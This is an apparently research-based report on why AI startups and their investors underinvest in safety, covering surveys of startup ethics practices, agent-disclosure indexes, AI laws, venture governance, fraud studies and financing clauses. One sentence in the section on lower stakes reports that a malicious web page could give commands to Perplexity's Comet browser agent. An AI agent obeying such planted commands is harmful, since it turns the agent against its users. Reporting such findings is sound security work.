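In Bessen and colleagues' main sample of 160 startups, 93 (58%) had a set of ethical principles for AI. Because of these principles, 37 startups reported turning down business, 33 had stopped using some of their training data, and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half of the startups with principles, or about three in ten of the whole sample, had done at least one of these.

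The true shares may be lower, because founders who care about ethics were probably more willing to answer. Bessen and colleagues adjusted for the age and location of the startups that replied, but could not adjust for founders' attitudes to ethics.

Startups were more active if they worked with other technology firms to get data or had already responded to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. In the table of regression coefficients, a value of 0.23 means that startups with that characteristic were 23 percentage points more likely to have taken the step, after allowing for size and location.

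| Step | Gets data through another technology firm | Had responded to GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI principles | +0.229 | +0.238 |
| Dropped training data | +0.150 | +0.184 |
| Turned down business | +0.233 | +0.080 (not significant) |
| Dismissed an employee | +0.097 | +0.050 (not significant) |

Bessen and colleagues suggest that large technology firms pass their standards on to the startups they work with, or prefer partners that already have principles. But the survey asked only about "other technology firms", which could be of any size. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) covers a larger sample of 376 startups. Of these, 48% shared data with a technology firm, but only 15% did so with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

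The link between GDPR and dropping data is also weaker than it looks. A startup counted as having responded to GDPR if it had created a new position, moved resources or deleted data to comply, so the same deletion could count both as a response to the law and as a costly step taken on principle.

The results from Impink's sample were otherwise similar. About 59% of startups had principles, 36% had sought expert advice on ethics and 24% had offered training on unconscious bias. The response rate was 8%, so the same kind of founder may be overrepresented in both sets of results.

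### What engineers do with other companies' models

Written principles reveal little about how developers work day to day. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people who build software on models trained by others, and surveyed another 86. Five of the interviewees worked in small organisations, three in medium-sized ones, seven in large ones and three on open-source projects.

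Fourteen of the 18 said they tested their models for safety, but their methods varied widely. One team picked questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe. Others combined automatic scoring with human review. Before they started building, only five had read about the safety of the model they chose, and only three had examined the data behind it.

Developers also paid little attention to what happened after release. Seven interviewees monitored their models' inputs and outputs. Collecting users' feedback about safety was the least common practice in the survey, and about 13% of respondents never did it. Yet when Gao and colleagues classified 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, 31% involved people using a system irresponsibly, relying on it too much or using it for something it was not built to do. Tests before release can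 easily miss such problems.

Gao and colleagues use two interviewees to show how company size matters. Company policy required one to encrypt data before transferring it. The other worked in a small team that relied on a verbal agreement not to take devices with sensitive data out of the office. The article describes the first interviewee's company as large, but its list of participants puts both interviewees in small organisations. The example may therefore show only that small organisations differ.

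### What developers of AI agents publish

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. They found published capability scores for nine.

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the 30 agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than just the model inside it, for only four of these: ChatGPT Agent and Codex from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use from Google.

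The index cannot establish that small companies test less than large ones. It included an agent only if the agent had a large public following, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several recognised industry groups. Most small developers do not meet these criteria. Staufer and colleagues also left out agents built for a single field, such as law, where many small companies work. They warn that smaller developers may behave differently.

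Among the companies that qualified, disclosure varied widely. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found all eight for Claude Code, but only one each for the agents of Moonshot AI and Manus, both much younger companies than Google.

A second index gives less reason to link small size with secrecy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assesses how much developers disclose about their main models. Seven of the 13 companies supplied their own reports (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). They included Writer and AI21 Labs, which are far smaller than Google or Amazon. Researchers had to compile the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

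The type of customer seems to matter more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* page reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest. They averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers can ask questions before they sign a contract, which may explain the difference, though four companies are too few to be sure.

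### How AI laws treat small developers

Lawmakers often require less of small developers, so legal duties may do little to offset weak incentives to spend on safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A startup that sends its users' requests to such a company's model has no duties under the act.

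The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a different approach. Small companies must follow its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but they can file simpler technical documents and face lower fines. For most violations, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including startups, the limit is whichever is lower. A startup with €20 million in the bank but only €2 million in sales would face a maximum of

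3% × €2 million = €60,000.

Such a fine would barely affect a decision about a safety programme costing millions. The act also sets extra duties for the most capable general models, which it presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Few small developers could pay for that much computing.

There are good reasons to give small companies lighter rules. The paperwork for one product may cost a ten-person company almost as much as it costs a large one, and heavy requirements could keep useful competitors out. But revenue and computing power are poor guides to the harm a product can do, because a small company's agent can reach thousands of people through a handful of business customers.

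GDPR, by contrast, applies to companies of every size, though smaller ones get limited relief on record-keeping. In the 2021 survey, 63% of startups had changed their staffing, resources or data because of it. Small developers therefore do respond to a law that covers them, but it is unclear how much GDPR changed their wider ethical practices.

### Lack of money and staff

The simplest explanation for weak safety work is that small companies cannot afford more. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. More than 120 of the studies mentioned a lack of organisational support for "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Deng and colleagues conclude, citing six of the studies, that startups find it harder to secure this support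 than large technology companies do.

In one of the six, published in 2021, Crockett and colleagues found that people in small businesses and startups understood why they should check their models for bias, but pressure to survive and the pace of development left them little room to do so. This suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle, at least for bias. However, someone can know that a problem exists and still greatly underrate how likely it is to cause an accident.

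Most of the evidence in the review comes from interviews, where people may find it easier to blame a tight budget than a lack of interest. Gao and colleagues' survey also suggests that money is only part of the problem. The table shows how strongly respondents agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that each difficulty was a challenge.

| Difficulty | Average score | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Too few staff | 4.26 | 83% |
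| Gaps in technical knowledge | 4.21 | 86% |
| Models that are hard to interpret | 4.17 | 87% |
| No suitable tests or benchmarks | 4.09 | 85% |
| Too little money and time | 4.00 | 74% |
| Safety measures that reduce performance | 3.72 | 64% |

Among the 11 difficulties in Gao and colleagues' study, a shortage of staff and poor documentation tied for the highest score, while a lack of money and time came second to last. The differences in score are small, and Gao and colleagues did not report the answers by company size. But businesses in general also name gaps in knowledge as an obstacle more often than budget, by 59% to 48% in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of a yearly report on the state of AI. A startup with more money might still struggle to find people who know how to test its product.

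Size alone did not explain much in the 2021 survey either. Among startups with more than 50 employees, 75% had AI principles, compared with 60% of smaller ones. Both figures are above the overall 58%, so they probably leave out some respondents. But after Bessen and colleagues adjusted for other differences between startups, those with fewer than 11 employees were about as likely to have principles as larger ones.

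Scarcity is a real constraint for startups that have raised much less than the one in the worked example. If that startup spends its $20 million evenly over the typical fourteen months between funding rounds, the $2 million safety programme uses up about six weeks of its runway. For a company that raised only $5 million, the same programme would use up more than five months, and the company might not survive to its next round.

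The startup in the example could afford the programme but declines it because it protects only $1.5 million of its owners' wealth. The founder might well still tell an interviewer that money was tight. Investors would also have reason to fund safety work that raised the value of their shares by more than it cost. A shortage of money for safety can therefore result from weak incentives rather than being a separate cause of low safety spending. It is a separate cause when a company cannot raise money even for measures that would benefit its owners, or cannot hire the people it needs.

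### Reliance on the model supplier

A small developer may also do little safety work because it expects its supplier to have done it. Almost all the agents in the AI Agent Index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers test them and add safeguards. Eight of the 18 people Gao and colleagues interviewed said they relied on the suppliers of their models or tools to follow good safety practice. Repeating a competent supplier's tests would waste money, so spending little on safety can be sensible.

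How much protection would a supplier have to provide? Suppose the 2% risk of an incident in the worked example assumes no help from the supplier, and the startup's own programme would remove three quarters of whatever risk remains. If the supplier's safeguards lower the risk to r, the programme avoids harm worth

75% × r × $400 million.

This exceeds the programme's $2 million cost if r is above about 0.67%. The startup could skip its own programme without underinvesting only if the supplier removed at least two thirds of the original risk.

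Whether suppliers achieve this depends on the kind of accident. A supplier can train a model to refuse requests for dangerous information, and those refusals often carry over to a startup's product. But the supplier cannot know that the startup has given an agent permission to delete customer accounts. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent's safety depends on its tools, memory and planning as well as on the model, so testing the model alone can give false assurance.

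Developers also have trouble finding out what their suppliers have tested. Poor documentation of models and data was the other top-scoring difficulty in Gao and colleagues' survey. One interviewee said published tests often did not match a project's tasks.

Some companies in the middle of the supply chain pass safety work on to their customers. Zapier and Salesforce, whose platforms let businesses build their own agents, generally offer safeguards as optional extras. A business customer may assume that the platform provider has dealt with the risk, while the provider expects the customer to switch the safeguards on. This gap in protection can appear even when neither company is short of money or under pressure from investors.

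### Lower stakes and unpublished work

Some small developers may do little about safety because their products can't cause much harm. In the 2021 survey, which gives this idea some support, the share of startups with AI principles ranged from 52% to 91% depending on the industry they sold to. Bessen and colleagues suggest that companies handling sensitive data, such as patients' records, have more reason to adopt such principles.

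Startups may also be less likely to adopt principles when following them could mean giving up data they depend on. Startups without principles were more likely to call data the most important resource in their market, and 78% of them used neural networks, which often need a lot of it.

The gaps in public safety information in the AI Agent Index are hard to explain by low stakes. Browser agents, which fill in forms and make purchases on websites, operate with some of the least human supervision. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 60% of the safety items they checked on these agents, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. In 2025, security researchers showed that attackers could use a malicious web page to give commands to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Perplexity had published research on preventing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation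 of Comet itself.

Agents that work mainly inside a company's own systems can do less damage elsewhere, so the stakes may be lower. HubSpot's agents, for example, act mainly on their customers' internal databases. Even so, the agent in the worked example, which also works mainly with internal records, can expose the personal details of thousands of shoppers.

Companies may also do safety work without publishing it. HubSpot hired a security firm to try to break into its agent platform, but released neither the methods nor the results. A startup has even less reason to publish, since a report takes staff time and could help competitors or people suing the company. Staufer and colleagues distinguished between finding no information about a safeguard and confirming that it did not exist. They gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive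 comments.

At most 25 of the 30 agents therefore went without internal safety tests, and the true number is probably much lower. Most of the developers in Gao and colleagues' confidential interviews did test their models, which supports this view. The interviews also show that unpublished testing can amount to trying a few questions by hand.

### Large companies under pressure

Scarcity is not the whole explanation, because rich companies have the same problem. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examined Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through their policies, public statements and press coverage. All four had formal principles and review bodies. Frimpong argues that competition left these bodies in place but reduced their influence. Reviewers had less time, could advise but not stop a release, and shared responsibility with so many other departments that nobody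 clearly had final authority.

The evidence differs by company. Frimpong points to Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and its later cuts to teams working on responsible innovation. Prominent safety researchers left OpenAI during disputes over how fast to release products. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft, and bases the inference that its review system was under strain mainly on how fast the company was adding AI to its products.

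Frimpong's study is weak evidence that competition caused the changes. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over AI ethics, so the study could not show how often competition leaves safety work intact. One researcher interpreted all the documents, without interviews or internal records, and the study included no small companies for comparison.

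Other research on large companies has similar findings. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) compared the websites, technical documents and chatbots of four developers, including Google and OpenAI. It concluded that responsible AI was not a priority for them, and that they wrote more about topics covered by law than about voluntary ones such as accountability. Deng and colleagues report that managers often resist responsible AI work that would cost money or delay a launch.

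Large companies have resources that startups lack. Deng and colleagues found that more companies had set up specialist roles, regular fairness tests and formal review since 2023. Large and small developers could therefore fail in different ways, since a small one may have nobody whose job is to object to a release, while a large one may have safety staff but overrule them.

Google, Meta and Microsoft are profitable listed companies that do not depend on venture funding. If competition weakened safety work there, it could do the same in a startup whose investors never asked for speed. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment often chose the unsafe option even though they had no investors.

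### Investor pressure or plain scarcity

If startups neglect safety because they lack money, those that have raised more should do more safety work. If they neglect it because investors push them to hurry, startups with venture money should do less than equally well-funded startups without it.

One result in the 2021 survey supports investor pressure as an explanation. Startups with institutional funding from a Series A or later round were 25 percentage points less likely to have AI principles (a coefficient of −0.251). The margin of error is wide, at roughly 7 to 43 points, but if scarce resources were the only cause, these startups should have been more likely to have principles.

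It is also the opposite of what the paper's abstract states, which is that such startups were more likely to have principles. The abstract seems to rely on a separate analysis, in which Bessen and colleagues looked at institutional funding together with any funding received before the end of 2019. The combination of the two had a positive coefficient of 0.366, but each type of funding also had a negative coefficient of its own. For a startup with both, the total is

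−0.470 − 0.062 + 0.366 = −0.166.

Such startups were therefore about 17 percentage points less likely to have principles than startups with neither type of funding. They were more likely to have principles only when compared with other startups funded before the end of 2019. The claim about investors is missing from the abstract of the version published in July 2022, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*.

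The negative result is too unreliable to settle the question. The paper gives the share of startups with later-stage institutional funding as 11% in one place and 24% in another (about 18 or 38 companies). Principles also take little effort to write, so a startup without them is not necessarily spending less on safety.

The results for costly steps tend in the opposite direction. Startups funded before the end of 2019 were 12.5 percentage points more likely to have turned down business on principle, although this difference was only weakly significant. They were no more likely to have dropped data or dismissed anyone. A company with more cash can more easily refuse a customer, so the difference in refusing business is more consistent with a shortage of money than with investor pressure.

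Another result from Impink's larger sample is hard to reconcile with investors punishing caution. Startups that had dropped data, turned down business or hired programmers from minority groups tended to receive more venture funding later. Having principles made no difference to funding. Investors may value companies that make such sacrifices, or promising startups may find it easier both to raise money and to turn down business. Either way, investors have more reason to object when a startup holds back a release than when it refuses a customer on ethical grounds.

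Most of the other evidence does not distinguish between the two explanations. The AI Agent Index does not compare developers by who owns them, and the transparency index compares them by type of customer. Gao and colleagues asked about money and time in a single question and did not ask who set the budget or the deadline. An engineer who says there is no time to test may work for a company that is about to run out of cash, or for a well-funded one whose investors expect a launch before the next funding round.

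## Whether investors restrain founders

Investors can protect the public from a careless founder only if they have the power to step in and something to gain by it. Founders now keep control of their companies for longer, and the investors in the worked example would gain nothing by insisting on the safety programme. The older account of venture capital, in which funds sit on boards to keep founders in check, rests on the assumption that investors have both the power and the incentive to do so.

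### The tools and their limits

The usual terms of a venture deal give investors several ways to influence a founder.

| Tool | What investors can do with it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | With a majority, order a test or postpone a release | With a minority, they can only ask and argue |
| Vetoes | Block certain decisions, such as a sale of the company | A veto cannot start anything, including a safety programme |
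| Staged money | Withhold a payment if the company misses a milestone | It affects only what the milestone covers |
| Replacing the founder | Remove someone who ignores a danger | It takes control of the board and may come too late |
| Refusing the next round | Leave the company short of cash | Other funds may step in |

Safety spending depends heavily on whether investors control a majority of the board or hold only vetoes. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves large budget items. Investors with only vetoes can stop a founder from selling the company cheaply, but they cannot make the founder pay for a safety test.

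*Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) traced who sat on the boards of 7,780 startups between 2002 and 2017. Founders and other executives controlled 47% of boards at the first round of funding. After the second round, 36% of companies had shared control, in which neither side held a majority and an independent director could break a tie. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards.

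Investors now gain control later than they used to. After the second funding round, they controlled 60% of boards at startups that first raised money in 2003, but only about 25% at those that first raised money in 2013. Founder control almost doubled between the two groups. Ewens and Malenko attribute the change to founders' stronger bargaining position, since more funds competed to invest and many startups needed less money. After Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, investors were less likely to control the boards of startups that no longer had to buy their own machines.

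The same reasoning suggests that founders who build on another company's model will tend to keep control, because they need little money to start. Founders who train their own models need more money early and may have to give up more control to get it. Nobody appears to have checked this for AI companies.

In extreme cases, investors do without oversight. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX raised billions of dollars while its founder was the only member of its board, according to ECGI's *Board dynamics over startup life cycle*. Directors can also lose their seats. In 2023 a lawsuit accused Ryan Breslow, the founder of the payments company Bolt, of borrowing $30 million against the company's assets, failing to repay it and removing directors who tried to protect the company. The parties settled in 2024.

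### Why investors might not use their power

Suppose the investors in the worked example controlled the board and knew the true risk of an incident. Their fifth of the company is worth $20 million, so the safety programme would protect

1.5% × $20 million = $300,000

of their money. Their share of its $2 million cost would be $400,000. They would turn it down, and if it also delayed the product, they would lose another $2 million. More power for these investors would not make the public any safer.

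The result changes if the company grows. Suppose it is now worth $400 million, the investors still own a fifth, and the programme would cause no delay. The programme would protect $1.2 million of the investors' money, and their share of its cost would still be $400,000. An optimistic founder who puts the risk at 0.4% would think it protected only $1.2 million of the whole company's value, and would refuse to pay $2 million for it. The investors could overrule the founder if they had a board majority, but not if they had only vetoes.

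Investor oversight can correct a founder's mistake when an accident would destroy something investors want to keep, but it does little to prevent harm the company would never have to pay for. Even the parent companies in Akey and Appel's study, which could control their subsidiaries' spending, let pollution rise once the law protected them from the clean-up costs.

### What lawsuits reveal about oversight

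Researchers have few comparable records of accidents at startups, but they can use lawsuits to study fraud. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers 614 cases of allegations that American venture-backed startups founded since 2000, or their founders, misled people about something important, such as the company's finances or technology. The cases came from regulators, prosecutors, private lawsuits and news reports. The median company had raised $47 million by the time the allegations emerged.

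Among startups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% had faced such an allegation. Judging by these cases, the share committing fraud in a given year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Stricter enforcement probably does not explain the rise, because the rate fell over the same period among companies owned by private equity funds, which buy established businesses and face similar scrutiny from regulators.

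Dyck and colleagues studied 4,094 companies that listed on a stock exchange between 2002 and 2024. After allowing for industry, year, size and growth, venture-backed companies were 4.4 percentage points more likely than others to face a class action for fraud that began within two years of listing. The difference equals 54% of the average rate for all the companies in that comparison. It came mainly from the years after 2012, when founder-friendly financing terms, which leave founders with board control, larger stakes and job security, had become common.

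Dyck and colleagues next asked which startups commit fraud. They followed almost 79,000 venture-backed companies from their founding and recorded the year in which any alleged fraud began. The table shows how much more or less often fraud began in companies with certain features. The first row compares companies with founder-controlled boards to all others, and the remaining rows give changes relative to the average rate.

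| Feature of the company | Difference in how often fraud began |
|---|---|
| Founders control the board | +88% |
| Investors own 10% more of the company | −22% |
| One more investor | +8.4% |
| 10 points more of the investors are not independent venture funds | +8.4% |
| 10 points more of the money carries a liquidation preference above the amount invested | +15% |
| A single founder | +18% |

The 88% applies to a low base rate, since fraud began in only about 0.067% of company-years. Founders controlled the board in roughly half of the years with data. On those figures, about nine in 1,000 founder-controlled companies would commit detected fraud over ten years, compared with about five in 1,000 others.

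The result for liquidation preferences fits the theory that they encourage founders to gamble. Terms that protect investors' money can therefore lead founders to take risks that oversight is meant to prevent.

The five governance features in the study had about 5.6 times the predictive power of the five founder traits (founding alone, earlier startups, education, gender and age). Dyck and colleagues conclude that a company's governance matters much more than the kind of person who founded it. The comparison suggests that investors learn little from a founder's age or university. But none of the five traits measures overconfidence, so the comparison leaves open how much a founder's beliefs matter.

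Fraud was also more common among startups that raised their first venture money when valuations in their industry were high. A one-standard-deviation rise in valuations was associated with a 27% higher chance of later fraud. To get closer to a causal estimate, the researchers used data on money flowing into buyout funds over the previous three years, which tends to rise with the supply of venture capital but should have no direct link to startup fraud. This method gave a much larger estimate of 139%. AI companies received most of the world's venture investment in 2025, so today's AI startups may be more likely to commit fraud if the pattern continues.

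### Undetected fraud and other explanations

Researchers can count only the frauds that someone noticed. If people watch some startups more closely than others, a difference in lawsuits may reflect the attention and not the conduct. Dyck and colleagues deal with this in several ways:

- They include 85 dismissed lawsuits and 17 allegations from the news, because courts often dismiss cases for procedural reasons.
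- They predict when a fraud began, which is further removed from the attention that exposed it.
- They adjust for age, size, valuation and industry, all of which affect how closely outsiders watch a company.
- They compare each company with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference in how visible it is.
- They repeat the analysis on newly listed companies, which all face intense scrutiny.

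Among the newly listed companies, those whose founders had controlled the board before the listing were 42% more likely to face a class action. This supports the main finding, although the effect is about half as large.

The method assumes that a board's make-up does not affect whether a fraud comes to light. That is plausible for cases that regulators bring, since regulators usually cannot see a startup's internal contracts, but less so for lawsuits that investors bring. Investors who control a board can dismiss a dishonest founder quietly, while those without control may have to sue. A company with more investors also has more people who might sue it. Both effects would make oversight look more effective than it is.

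The links between governance and fraud are also correlations, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. A founder who plans to deceive investors may bargain harder for control. Comparing the same company at different times rules out lasting traits of this kind as an explanation, but not causes that change over time.

### Whether markets punish founders and investors

If investors refused to fund anyone accused of fraud, founders might behave well even without a watchful board. Dyck and colleagues matched each accused founder with a similar one who had never faced an accusation. Six years later, the accused founders had started about as many venture-backed companies as the others (0.017 more, against an average of about 1.3). Investors may not mind the accusations, but the study's cases include allegations that courts never upheld, and some investors may have concluded that a founder had done nothing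 wrong.

A false statement about a startup can seem to matter little. For example, Roy Lee, the head of the AI startup Cluely, admitted in 2026 that he had lied about the company's revenue (Epstein, 2026, *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation*). Lee replied to the news reports with a video that two million people watched. It is too early to tell whether the episode will affect his ability to raise money.

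Poor oversight has harmed the funds themselves. Tian, Udell and Yu (2015), in *Disciplining Delegated Monitors*, studied 1,391 venture-backed companies that listed between 1995 and 2005. Of these, 205 faced lawsuits over false accounts from before the listing or the two years after it. The study compared the same venture firms before and after such a fraud became public.

Over the following three years, these firms raised about 40% less money from their limited partners. They joined smaller groups of investors, which were less likely to include firms more reputable than themselves. Their other companies were 16.7% less likely to go public. The firms that had led the investment or come in early suffered most, which suggests that the market was punishing poor oversight and not just bad luck. When Tian and colleagues matched each firm with a similar one that had avoided fraud, most of the results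 held, but the difference in overall rates of successful exits was no longer clear.

These results are less reassuring for AI for two reasons. The penalties were weaker when many companies were committing fraud at the same time, so if most AI startups skimped on testing, their investors might also escape blame. The data also predate the spread of founder-friendly terms. A fund now has to protect its reputation both with limited partners, who want it to watch founders, and with founders, who may prefer a fund that leaves them alone.

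Lawsuits give investors another reason to pay attention. Epstein describes research by Abe Cable and Emily Strauss, who found that about a quarter of active venture firms were involved in at least one lawsuit between 2014 and 2025. When a startup collapses, people who lost money look for someone who can still pay, and a venture firm often can. But the main legal claims in those lawsuits concern securities, business dealings and directors' duties. Someone hurt by a startup's product would usually have to show that the fund itself did something wrong, because limited liability protects it as a shareholder.

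### From fraud to accidents

Fraud mostly hurts a company's investors. They were among the victims in 89% of the cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission brought, and the general public in 6.5%. In the Justice Department's criminal cases, the figures were 69% and 22%. A fund that looks for fraud is protecting its own money, so the study tests oversight where investors have the strongest reason to provide it.

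The study also left out misconduct that involved no deception, such as violations of labour law, so it would not cover a founder who tells the board that the company will skip a safety test. The investors may agree with the plan, and honest reporting would then not protect the public. The 2021 survey linked institutional funding to fewer written AI principles. That link is unreliable, but it gives no sign that investors demand caution.

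The result applies better when a founder lies about safety. Theranos, which claimed to have a breakthrough in blood testing, misled investors, doctors and patients about the same technology. Some patients received wrong diagnoses or late treatment. An investor who had insisted on checking the machines, even if only to protect the investment, would have protected patients too. Claims about products made up 24% of the regulator's cases, compared with 70% for claims about finances.

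An AI company could deceive people in a similar way by reporting a safety test it never ran. Investors would want to know, because the claim affects what the company is worth. The evidence on fraud therefore supports investor oversight as a remedy for false safety claims. It gives much less support to the idea that investors will make an honest founder spend more on safety than the owners would gain from it.

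### Money with conditions about outsiders

Some lenders and investors require companies to protect people who have no part in the deal. Development finance institutions, which governments set up to fund businesses in poorer countries, have the most experience of this. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, makes its clients meet standards on matters such as pollution, working conditions and the resettlement of local people. The financing contract includes these duties, so the IFC can withhold further payments from a client that breaks them.

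People affected by a project that the International Finance Corporation (IFC) finances can complain to a separate office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman. The office can investigate the IFC and publish its findings, but it cannot order anyone to pay compensation. It still gives outsiders a way to complain, which an ordinary investment does not.

The Equator Principles apply similar standards to commercial banks. A group of banks launched them in 2003 for large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. Banks that sign up assess each project's risks, require an independent review of the most hazardous projects and write the borrower's duties into the loan agreement. Each bank enforces its own contracts. No outside regulator checks the result, and a bank may leave at any time.

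It is hard to establish how much either system changes conduct. Companies that accept strict conditions may already be more careful, and those with something to hide can borrow elsewhere. Equator banks publish counts of projects by risk category, which show how widely the rules apply but give little information about accidents or pollution. A convincing study would compare similar projects with and without the conditions, or follow the same companies as the conditions changed.

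Venture funds would also find such conditions harder to enforce. A bank can declare a loan in default and demand its money back, but a fund that has bought shares usually cannot return them. An engineer can also inspect a dam's fixed design before construction, while a startup may change its AI agent every week. Funds come closest to a lender's leverage when they invest in stages, as long as the startup still needs the next payment.

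Venture contracts have begun to include some conditions of this kind. Britain's model documents for early-stage investments added environmental, social and governance terms in 2023, according to Marriott Harrison's *MH guidance on BVCA new model documents Feb 2023* (2023). The company makes promises about its present situation, called warranties, and about its future conduct, called undertakings. Investors can choose whether to enforce them. A neighbour or customer harmed by the company is not a party to the contract.

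### Safety clauses in AI financing documents

Standard investment contracts also include clauses on AI. UK Private Capital's *Model Documents for Early Stage Investments* (2025) lists AI warranties among the additions made to the British documents in February 2025. The American model documents from NVCA now contain some too. Lawyers treat these documents as a starting point, so an actual deal may omit or weaken the clauses.

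Orrick's *Part 1* (2026) explains that the two sets differ in how much they cover. Orrick is a law firm that helped write the British version.

| Subject | American model documents | British model documents |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Generative AI tools | All AI and machine learning |
| Main promises | The company follows licences and laws, and AI use has not put its intellectual property at risk | The company collects data lawfully, keeps records and has policies for ethical use |
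| Harm to others | Only through the general promise to obey the law | AI systems do not pose a risk or cause harm |
| Allowance for what the company does not know | Little | Optional for some promises |

The promise in the British set that AI systems "do not pose a risk or cause harm" is the closest either set comes to a safety clause. Hardly any company could make that promise if it were taken literally. The startup in the worked example has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident, so its founder would have to disclose that risk as an exception. Investors would then know about the danger, but they could still invest without asking the company to reduce it.

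A broken warranty gives the investors a claim for money. In the worked example, this claim would be worth little after an incident because the company would have failed. Even if the company could pay, the money would go to the investors and leave less for the retailers' customers. In German contracts, founders often give warranties alongside the company. A founder who could lose personal savings has a stronger reason to check the facts, although any payment would still go to the investors.

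These clauses mainly cover privacy, cybersecurity, intellectual property and fairness, according to Orrick's *Part 2* (2026). Several of them protect outsiders as well as investors. For example, a company that keeps personal data secure avoids a fine and also protects its customers. But the clauses were designed mainly to show investors what they are buying, and Orrick advises startups to negotiate them and to promise only what they can deliver.

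Staged funding could restrain founders more. NVCA (2025) added standard wording for investments paid in instalments, with later payments depending on a date or a milestone. Investors could choose a safety test as the milestone. In the worked example, they could pay $10 million upfront and the other $10 million after an independent tester confirmed that the safety programme was working. A founder who refused to spend $2 million on the programme would then not receive the second payment.

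Such a clause would need a precise test and a tester whom neither side could pressure. Mondaq's *Milestone Money* warns founders about vague milestones and about terms that let investors alone decide whether the company has met them. The larger obstacle is that the investors in the worked example would lose $100,000 by insisting on the programme, even if it caused no delay, so they would include the clause only if someone else gave them a reason to.

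### Responsible-AI pledges

In November 2023, 35 venture firms, including General Catalyst, Insight Partners and Lux Capital, signed voluntary commitments drawn up by Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit group of investors and technology executives. The US Commerce Department had advised on the text. InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) reports that signers promised to encourage startups to build internal support for responsible AI, forecast risks and benefits, and test their products for safety. A longer guide explained how to do so.

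The commitments had sounded stricter a month earlier, when Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023) reported that signers would agree to disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and carry out any improvements. InvestmentNews described the final commitments as open-ended. They were not binding, and enforcement was left to venture firms and startups. The group's director, Gaurab Bansal, hoped that founders and investors would hold each other to their promises.

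Safety most needs the pledge to be enforced when a founder and an investor both want to release a product quickly, but then neither has a reason to complain that the other has broken it. The public cannot complain either, because it does not see what they agreed. No one has published a comparison of startups backed by funds that signed the pledge with similar startups backed by other funds, so the pledge's effect on safety is unknown.

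A later survey suggests that many funds would struggle to keep such a promise. Reframe Venture, a network for responsible investing, questioned 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026 (Fehlinger, *Pioneering VC Survey*, 2026). About 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices would do better financially. But only 14%, or about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good (ImpactAlpha, *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*). Just 27% thought they had enough expertise. Fewer than half looked at responsible AI before investing (UK Private Capital, *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture*, 2026).

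Respondents probably care more about the subject than most investors do, so the industry-wide figures may be lower. The survey also had no question about whether any startup had changed its conduct. And if investors really expect responsible companies to earn more, it is odd that so few examine the matter before they invest. They may lack the skill, or may find it easier to agree with a survey question than to turn down a promising deal.

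Pressure from limited partners could matter more than a pledge, because funds depend on their money. About half of the investors in the survey expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised a fund. In a separate survey of limited partners, three in four were worried about the wider risks AI poses across their investments, according to ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*. A pension fund with money in thousands of companies has some reason to care about damage that one startup does to the others. It could ask a venture fund's managers to put safety milestones in their contracts, and refuse to invest in their next fund if they did not. The penalties that Tian and colleagues measured show that limited partners can act this way, at least when they have lost money.

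### Companies that limit their investors' control

Some AI companies have tried to protect safety by giving investors less power. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. It has also given an independent trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to choose a majority of its board.

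Small developers can also become public benefit corporations at little cost. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, is one and has still raised venture money. Under the law of Delaware, where most venture-backed startups are registered, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. They generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares to sue. In most startups, the founders and investors are therefore the only people able to enforce the public purpose.

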